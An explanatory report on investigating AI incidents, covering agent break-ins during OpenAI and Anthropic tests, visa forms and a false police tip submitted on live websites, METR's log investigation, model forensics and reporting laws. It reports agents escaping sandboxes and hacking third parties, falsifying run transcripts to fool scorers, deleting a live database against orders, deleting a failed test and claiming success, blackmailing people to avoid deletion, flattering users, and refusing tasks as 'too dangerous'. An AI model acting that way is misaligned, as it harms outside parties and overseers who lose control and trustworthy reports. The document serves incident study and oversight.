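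Anthropic was also producing training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns, faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents but has not found a definite root cause for the models' biased reasoning.

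The September assessment also describes how Anthropic decided which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. The first version's training included impossible tasks and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazy, so Anthropic left them out of the second version's training. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

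In this decision, people's impressions favoured Anthropic's second version, while the measurements showed faint signs of a problem. OpenAI had the reverse before the GPT-4o launch, with measurements that favoured release and people's impressions that counted against it. Trusting testers over measurements would therefore have helped OpenAI but not Anthropic. In both cases, though, the company had weak evidence of a problem and chose the model that people preferred to use.

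The open connection remains poorly explained. Anthropic attributes it to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but does not say what each company had assumed or which of them should have checked. Milch and Laumann found a similar cause in offshore incidents, where the division of roles between an operator and its contractors was often unclear. Anthropic wrote in August that its internal security had not contributed, because the incidents took place in someone else's environment. That is fair if "internal security" means only the protection of Anthropic's own systems. But Anthropic chose the partner, supplied a model without its usual safeguards and decided how closely to monitor the runs. An MTO team would count all of this as part of Anthropic's organisation.

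Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to check before every test that the environment is sealed, to monitor runs as they happen and to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts. It also asked them to confirm that each task can be solved. OpenAI's plan of action does not include this last check, although unsolved tasks contributed heavily to the Hugging Face incident. METR, which also assessed the OpenAI agents, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently.

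### Forms on live government websites

On 9 October 2026 the company described a further set of cases, which it considers much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides them into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
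- using link-shortening services to get past limits on the model's web tool

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic did not name the organisations and left out some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Other writers have identified some of the agencies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and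 the other 19 to August.

The false tip went to the Philadelphia police and was about an unsolved homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told the department it had seen someone matching a description. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Hoefer notes that the police criticised the delay.

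The broken practice form was the immediate technical cause of the visa applications, and it resembles the causes of more serious incidents. In May, OpenAI's agents could not open files their tasks depended on, and two of the Claude models in the hacking tests could no longer reach their targets. In each case, an agent could not complete its task as intended and had a route to the outside world. That route was a latent condition, which did no harm while agents could complete their tasks as intended.

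The application in May was a warning, but 19 more followed in August, when Anthropic was already searching its transcripts for break-ins. Such a search can easily miss a form that a model sends to a public website, because the model does not have to get past any security. On the organisational side, an MTO team would want to know whether anyone had read the May transcript and why a test with a practice form needed a connection to the live internet.

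*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a stronger barrier than training a model to leave real forms alone, but it makes the tests less realistic.

### The four cases in one table

The following table is the author's own reading of the published accounts. The companies did not sort their causes in this way.

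| Case | Human causes | Technical causes | Organisational causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers noticed a problem but did not identify it as sycophancy | New reward signal; A/B test that measured approval | Testers' doubts could not block a launch; no release test for sycophancy |
| Replit deletion | None established | Agent ignored an instruction; agent could change live data | Replit sold the agent before it separated development data from live data |
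| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training environments | Open internet connection; unreachable targets; reckless models with biased reasoning | Reliance on one barrier; little monitoring of partners' tests; unclear responsibility for checking the connection; choice of the more usable Mythos 5 |
| Forms on live websites | None established | Practice form that failed to load; live sites within reach; model that submitted the real form | Late detection |

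The column for human causes has the fewest entries, but people may still have made many mistakes. Companies tend to write "we decided" or "we missed", so readers can't tell whether one person misjudged the evidence or nobody was assigned to look at it. Those two explanations call for different remedies. Interviews with staff might show that some of the organisational causes in the table were human ones, or the reverse.

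### How well companies explain their decisions

After the Replit incident, Masad announced technical repairs but did not discuss the decisions behind the product. His posts were also too short to explain the technology well. The case therefore only partly fits the pattern that the Hugging Face incident might suggest, in which company post-mortems explain technology well and decisions badly.

The GPT-4o case counts against the claim. OpenAI set out the evidence on both sides, gave its reason for launching and admitted that it had made the wrong choice. It was less certain about the technical cause, saying only that several changes "may have played a part". Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 is another exception. It explains why the company preferred the second version and what it knew at the time, but its many pages on experiments and training data do not identify a definite root cause.

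In these cases, OpenAI and Anthropic explained a single choice between two options once they had accepted that it was wrong. They have said much less about standing arrangements that nobody may have consciously chosen, such as who checks a partner's network or who may restart a test. These arrangements are harder to reconstruct because there may have been no meeting and no minutes. An MTO investigation is meant to uncover them, and they usually affect more than one incident. Even in the two better accounts, the companies do not say who made the final decision or whether anyone objected.

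The date of an account also matters, because companies sometimes revise their explanations. OpenAI left the testers' doubts out of its first post on GPT-4o and included them in a second post a few days later. Anthropic replaced its explanation of the break-ins after about six weeks. Anyone who compiles incidents in a database should therefore record which version of an account they used and check later for a revised one, so that the database doesn't list causes the company no longer accepts.

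### Which incidents become public

These cases are not a random sample of what goes wrong with AI models. They became public for different reasons:

| Case | How it became public |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Hundreds of millions of people could see the behaviour for themselves |
| Replit deletion | The customer posted about it |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, then told the affected parties and published |
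| Forms on live websites | Anthropic found the actions in its transcripts, told the agencies and the White House, and published |

OpenAI and Replit could hardly have kept their cases quiet. Anthropic had more choice, at least at first, because the two organisations it could reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. Those incidents might never have become known without Anthropic's search, which it began only because of what had happened at another company.

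A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will therefore seem to have more incidents than one that does neither. Sweden's count of nuclear events similarly depended on reporting practice. Three of the five incidents examined so far, counting Hugging Face, arose wholly or mainly in companies' own tests. This may be because tests are dangerous, but companies also keep fuller records of tests than of their customers' work and are freer to search those records.

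Many failures in ordinary use never lead to a post-mortem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the AI research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In around 2 per cent of the sessions, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and a similar share contained severe attempts to evade monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Most companies would never publish a report about a deleted test, even though the same behaviour could do serious harm in a more important system. The sessions came from a public collection and from Transluce's own work, so the rates may not hold for coding agents in general.

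Selection also limits what anyone can learn about release decisions. The GPT-4o account describes one launch in which testers had doubts and turned out to be right. Judging how much weight such doubts deserve would also require information about launches that went well despite similar doubts and about updates that a company held back, and companies seldom publish either. Anthropic did mention one success in its August article. In February 2026 it noticed that Mythos Preview, a model still in training, was learning to game its rewards, for example by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier point.

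## Reading agent logs and re-running models to test a cause

An AI agent leaves a transcript of each step it took, and a developer who has kept the model can test many suspected causes by running it again with one condition changed. People who investigate industrial accidents have no such transcript and cannot rerun the events. In the pump example, the team had to reconstruct the handover from two technicians' memories, and it could not replay Monday evening with a full crew to see whether somebody would have opened the valve.

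Investigators can re-run a model to test a cause only if the company has kept the model and lets them run it. In the Hugging Face case, outside investigators had more than a thousand transcripts but could not run the model that did most of the hacking.

### How many runs a conclusion needs

In the example of the deleted photographs, the agent kept the photographs in 19 of 20 new runs when it was told to compare the contents of files. That figure means little by itself, because the agent might have kept them in most runs anyway. If the team also repeats the original task 20 times and the agent deletes the photographs in six of those runs, the deletion rate is 30 per cent with the original instructions and 5 per cent with the instruction to compare contents.

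If the new instruction made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in about 9 of every 100 such comparisons. Agents vary a good deal from run to run. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) report in *Toward Agentic Governance* that the same agent often responds differently to identical content in public forums, and that four deployment choices, usually invisible to the operator, each changed how often it responded. A single re-run therefore proves very little, and the team has to hold every setting constant except the one it is testing.

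How many runs the team needs depends mostly on the size of the difference. A standard formula gives the number for each condition:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 gives the team an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference.

| Rate under original condition | Rate under changed condition | Runs for each condition |
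|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | about 33 |
| 30% | 20% | about 290 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |

Rare behaviour takes many runs to study. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A clean result from a few runs doesn't prove much either, because an agent that deletes nothing in 20 runs could still have a true deletion rate of up to 14 per cent.

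Even with enough runs, the team learns only how the instruction affects the rate of deletion. In the example, the agent kept the photographs in 70 per cent of runs without the new instruction, so the lack of that instruction made the deletion more likely but not inevitable.

### Reading the transcripts first

Investigators can often get a hypothesis to test from the transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure based on current practice at the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, METR and other organisations. Analysts first decide what they want to know. They collect the logs in a database, find out how the task and the agent were set up, and read some transcripts by hand. Then they narrow the question to signals they can count, and build "scanners", which are programs or AI models that search all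 the transcripts for those signals.

Dubois and colleagues suggest reading a sample of transcripts by hand, including transcripts of different lengths, runs with error messages, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. In line with MTO practice, they also recommend looking for faults in the environment, such as a missing tool, before measuring what the model can do.

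Their own example shows why one search is rarely enough. Agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises, and people reading the logs found that some agents had refused steps they described as "too dangerous". A scanner searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those worded differently. AI scanners can catch more, but they find explicit signs better than subtle ones, and people still have to check the results.

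### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outsiders found when they analysed the logs of the Hugging Face break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had agreed to seven questions:

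1. Which models took part, and what did OpenAI use them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute?

OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions. The period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how the behaviour had arisen. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. None of the seven questions is about a decision OpenAI's staff made in response to a warning, so this mandate excluded most of what an MTO team would call organisational causes.

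METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over 100 in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report. METR also admits it worried that the investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and says this influenced some judgements during drafting, but it stands by its findings.

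The investigators worked mainly with over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. By the end of the first visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that these transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. With these, the investigators could find the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and the likely author of nearly all the others.

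Any investigator who depends on records from the company they are investigating could use this check. It needs two sources that should agree, and a random sample that the company did not choose.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the break-in. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that wanted to find solutions online. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed the main motive. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of those already established on the message board joined in. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

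### Credulous readers and falsified records

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). They gave much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could but often had to trust the agents' analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.

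More worryingly, the analysis agents tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second one thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action. The investigators were using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident, to examine the conduct of its own copies. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have detected them.

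The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of them, about 7 per cent. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But an earlier search for deception had missed these cases, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. A transcript is still much better evidence than a witness's memory of several million words, but investigators should compare it with records the agent could not reach, such as another company's server logs.

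The biggest gap was the lack of re-runs. The investigators could not run IM1, the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented anyone outside OpenAI from testing whether IM1 would have stayed in its sandbox if every task had been solvable. OpenAI says it moved the model to restricted storage, so the test may still be possible in a properly sealed environment.

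### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

OpenAI ran its own experiment, in which its product software and system prompt cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold compared with the simpler system prompts it uses for research models. OpenAI describes the result twice in its technical report, once for ChatGPT and once for its coding product, Codex, where it calls the experiments preliminary. Both times it says only that the tendency "can" drop that far.

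A reduction of that size would be strong evidence that an agent's setup affects how often it tries to break out. But OpenAI does not give the number of runs or the two rates, and the word "can" suggests that some comparisons showed a smaller effect. OpenAI also changed the software and the prompt together, so the result does not show which change mattered.

OpenAI also does not say in these passages which model it tested. It had shut down nearly all work with IM1's model family by 23 July, so it may well have used another model in the experiment. A prompt that restrains a public model might have less effect on one that learned in training to probe its surroundings.

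The result also doesn't explain why the agents tried to break out. To study that, OpenAI would have to leave the safeguards off and change something else, for example by replacing the unsolvable tasks with solvable ones. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough with so many agents. If half the agents compromised infrastructure without the product setup, 0.5 per cent would still do so with it, which is 50 agents in a test with 10,000.

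OpenAI also ran the automatic reviewer used in its products on transcripts from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This tests a barrier without re-running the agent. It helps investigators choose remedies, but it does not explain the behaviour that the barrier is supposed to stop.

### Model forensics

Researchers have begun to call the study of why a model did something bad "model forensics". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* illustrates the need for it with a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was trying to make a program faster, a filter that asks the user before any deletion should be enough, but if it meant to escape supervision, it would look for a way round the filter. The article calls the first case a mistake, because the model caused harm without realising it, and the second misalignment, because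 the model knowingly violated the user's intent.

The paper *Model Incrimination* describes a two-step procedure. Investigators read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then change the environment to test them. Since nobody knows the true motive, the paper relies on agreement between several independent experiments.

In one such investigation, Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, gave the model Kimi K2.5 an email to improve. A company in Myanmar was seeking investors, and among its documents was a legal review revealing that its main client used its product for mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. In 65 per cent of runs, the model added a warning to the email. They then removed different parts of the material:

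| Change to the material | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several kinds of concern removed together | about 3% |
| Surveillance replaced with mundane content | 0% |

Ethical concern was the largest cause, while legal risk and the protection of investors each had a smaller effect. The recipient also mattered. The model gave a warning in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board but only 23 per cent of those to a regulator, a difference one would not expect if ethical concern were the only cause.

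Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first. Once the stronger causes were gone, the move lowered the rate from 18 to 13 per cent. An investigator who tests one cause at a time can therefore miss a weaker cause while a stronger one is present. Change analysis has the same difficulty with small changes that matter only in combination.

The model's own explanations were a poor guide. It gave many reasons at once, and the one it mentioned most often did not have the largest measured effect. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that* points to a similar result with Kimi K2 Thinking, which had read a file containing a secret number. The model called this legitimate 80 per cent of the time when asked about it as its own action, but never when asked about it as someone else's. This is a good reason to distrust the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked".

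Another experiment tested whether a model was being lazy. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to code containing many errors that blocked its work. In 13 per cent of runs, it broke its instructions by getting round the check instead of fixing the errors. This rate fell steadily as the researchers reduced the number of errors, as one would expect if the model was avoiding effort. The researchers also let the model choose a narrow review of its work, which could have hidden the shortcut, but it did not choose this more often after cheating. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence that the model knew it was acting against the user's wishes. They warn that the second conclusion could easily be wrong, because the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

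*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it in 86 per cent of runs. When researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, the rate fell to 18 per cent. The instruction clearly contributed to the blackmail, but the remaining rate is still high. The list is also meant to make a point, so it cannot show how often innocent explanations are correct. Anthropic's explanation of its break-ins changed in the opposite direction, from an honest misunderstanding in July to recklessness in September.

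Most of these experiments took place in small environments that researchers had built. A real incident is harder to repeat, even if the company has saved all the records, because the agent may have used outside services that have since changed. Investigators can have another model imitate those services, but the agent may notice that something is artificial. Anthropic acknowledges that simulated deployments are "never perfect replicas of real ones" and that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation.

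### What a full inquiry would need

METR had described a much broader inquiry in July 2026, shortly before its first visit to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The table compares the access METR asked for with the access the August investigation had.

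| Access METR wanted | August investigation |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts or environments | Nearly complete transcripts for a limited period |
| Re-runs of all models involved | Not possible for IM1 |
| Staff interviews | Nine researchers, about the agents and the data |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without suspect data | Outside the agreed scope |

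The Decoder reports that METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months but also saw value in quicker, narrower ones. The August investigation was one of these. OpenAI found a rise in cheating and probing in its training records, which makes training a plausible cause, but many other things change during a training run.

Retraining is a more direct test. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes an example with OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published versions from intermediate stages of training. A harmful behaviour had appeared during a stage in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers ranked the training examples by how likely they were to have caused it. They either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated that stage of training. They compared the new models with one trained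 on the original data, using 120 prompts not used in training.

If a company retrains a model once without the suspect data and the new model behaves better, the data may not be the reason, because two training runs on the same data can also produce models that behave differently. Testing the models on more prompts does not solve this problem. Anthropic's two versions of Mythos 5 posed the same difficulty. A company could rarely afford to retrain a large model many times. It could repeat only the last part of the training, or use a smaller model, but it would then have to show that the result applies to the original.

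### Decisions outside the transcript

All these methods help to explain what a model did, but they are much less useful for explaining why managers gave it the chance to do it. METR reports that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments" on 7 July, but who gave the approval, and why, was outside the investigation's scope. Re-running IM1 could not answer those questions.

*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, criticised OpenAI's own report for a "distinct lack of self-reflection, especially about decision making and safety culture". OpenAI had left much of that subject to its separate review, and better access to the models would not have helped outsiders fill the gap.

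Investigators can run a limited experiment on human decisions to check their own hindsight. They could show the alert of 27 June, with the names disguised, to on-call engineers at other companies and ask whether they would stop the run. If most said they would let it continue, the rules and training for such alerts would deserve more attention than the individuals who were on duty. To find out whether the manager who approved the restart was under pressure to finish the tests, investigators would still have to ask the manager and read what people wrote at the time.

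## Rules for reporting AI incidents and sharing the data

Outsiders can find out why a manager restarted a test only if the company chooses to tell them or a law requires it to. As of December 2026, most laws on AI incidents require a company to report only what happened, and only if the harm is very severe. Official guidance and private agreements with outside investigators cover much more, but both are voluntary.

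### The rules in December 2026

In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. State laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how their developers can comply.

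| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Causes? | Organisational causes? | Outside investigation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers to a new state office | 72 hours | No | No | No |
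| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Not expressly | No | Not required, but the AI Office can open its own |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Yes | Partly | No |
| White House task force | AI developers to federal officials | Immediately | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

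California's reporting form has to cover the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. None of these items requires the company to state a cause.

The AI Act requires "relevant information" about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Companies that signed the more demanding code of practice promise to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. They also promise to update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The information about safeguards would be useful to an MTO team because it could reveal a decision to leave a monitor switched off. But a company could report that the monitor was off without explaining who decided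 this or why.

The White House has made the broadest and least specific demand. In October 2026 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. Until that process exists, companies have to guess what counts as an incident and what a report should contain.

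### The Hugging Face incident under these rules

California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's mandatory threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank. The wording of SB 53 makes this easy to understand. A "critical safety incident" has to be one of the following:

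- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

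Under the law, a risk is "catastrophic" only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The break-in injured nobody and did far less damage than that. It comes closest to fitting the fourth category, because some agents falsified records of their own runs. But they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and an official would still have to show that the falsification made a catastrophe materially more likely.

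New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their shorter deadline would not have helped. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold.

Even if the incident had qualified, California would have learned little from the report. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, the report would have been due by 4 August in California and by 23 July in New York. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either deadline. The form would not have required OpenAI to explain why the tests had restarted. Neither deadline would have applied in late May, when a team at OpenAI first saw disallowed internet access, because that event had hurt nobody.

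The European rules had more effect. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, and that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to notify anyone. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement of fundamental rights, and the break-in arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The code of practice allows five days for a first report on a serious breach, which would have given OpenAI until 25 July.

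This investigation could examine the decisions that OpenAI left out of its technical report, but only if the AI Office chooses to open it. GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

In two other cases, no reporting deadline clearly applied. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

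OpenAI's apology shows why reporting rules should let companies report an incident before they can fully explain it. A company rarely knows the causes within 72 hours, and it will be tempted to wait if it believes the report has to explain everything. The code of practice handles this well by separating the first report from the final one.

### The American incident practices

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten voluntary practices cover incidents that happen while companies train or test AI agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current US administration's term for AI.

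The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

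Applied to the cases in earlier sections, these definitions give very different results from the state laws:

| Event | Classification under the federal definitions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agent tries to reach the internet and fails (8 May) | Probably a near-miss |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet (26 May) | Control incident |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (11–13 July) | Control incident |
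| Claude model submits visa applications on a live website | Control incident, in Hoefer's reading |
| Replit agent deletes a live database | Probably a control incident, because the customer had told it to change nothing |
| EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Neither, because an attacker's hidden instructions directed the action |
| GPT-4o flatters its users | Neither, because the model crossed no limit set by its operator |

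Under these definitions, a company would have had something to report more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the definitions leave out a lot. A reporting scheme that covered only control incidents would not record the GPT-4o launch in the last row, which is one of the best-documented release decisions in AI.

Several of the practices match causes in the Hugging Face case. Companies should limit each agent's access to what its task needs, restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. They should also give outsiders a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel might have helped in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact for three days before realising they were probably investigating the same event.

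According to Hoefer's summary, the guidance on evidence calls for companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. It also provides channels for sharing information about incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. As written, the guidance comes closer to an MTO investigation than any of the state laws, but companies don't have to follow it.

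The agencies want each company to set criteria for judging how severe an incident is, but they list severity scores as future work. These criteria may matter more than the reporting channels, because OpenAI's on-call staff already knew on 27 June that agents were using the package server to communicate, and the staff let the run continue.

NIST is also working on the division of responsibility between companies, which caused trouble in Anthropic's tests and in many offshore incidents. More than 400 people attended its May 2026 workshop on incident management. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, companies that deploy models, and users.

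### GovAI's proposals

GovAI starts from the observation that the public heard about recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. Mandatory reporting uncovered none of them. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near-misses
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use
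3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the agent
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. test safe harbour arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry

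The second and third proposals would help an MTO analysis most. The best-documented break-ins happened in tests, and an independent investigator could interview the people who approved those tests. The fifth proposal takes fewer resources, and without it the company may delete the logs before an investigator arrives.

None of the seven items on the list expressly calls for a company to explain its managers' decisions. A regulator could adopt them all and still receive reports that describe the model at length but the organisation only briefly. A law that requires independent investigations should therefore also specify their scope. METR's inquiry at OpenAI in August was independent, but the agreed terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response to warnings.

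Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law as too narrow in another way, because it covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them, although the danger of an agent also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where it is used. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often can't see what happens to it after release. They also warn that no standards exist for incident reports or for the analysis that follows, so disclosures will be unreliable.

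### The case against wide duties

Companies can object to such proposals on at least four grounds.

Having to report one incident to several authorities is a burden American utilities already face with cyberattacks. Ampyx Cyber, a security consultancy, describes in its article *CIRCIA Harmonization* how one attack can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. From January 2027, an AI company could have to report one very severe incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and the White House would expect a report as well. The people writing these reports may also be the ones trying to stop the AI agents involved.

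AI agents misbehave far more often than nuclear reactors shut down, so a duty to report every case could produce too many trivial reports. Transluce found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of the coding sessions it studied. If that rate held for a company with a million sessions a day, reporting every such case would produce about 20,000 reports a day, and officials could easily miss an important one.

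Finding the serious cases also takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts after its four break-ins. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

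An explanation of why a model misbehaved may reveal trade secrets about how the company trained it. A company that expects its report to leak to competitors will write as little as possible.

**Security.** A detailed report on how agents escaped also shows others how to repeat the escape. If the report describes a flaw in widely used software that the manufacturer has not yet fixed, attackers can exploit that flaw against others. A central collection of such reports would be an attractive target for hackers.

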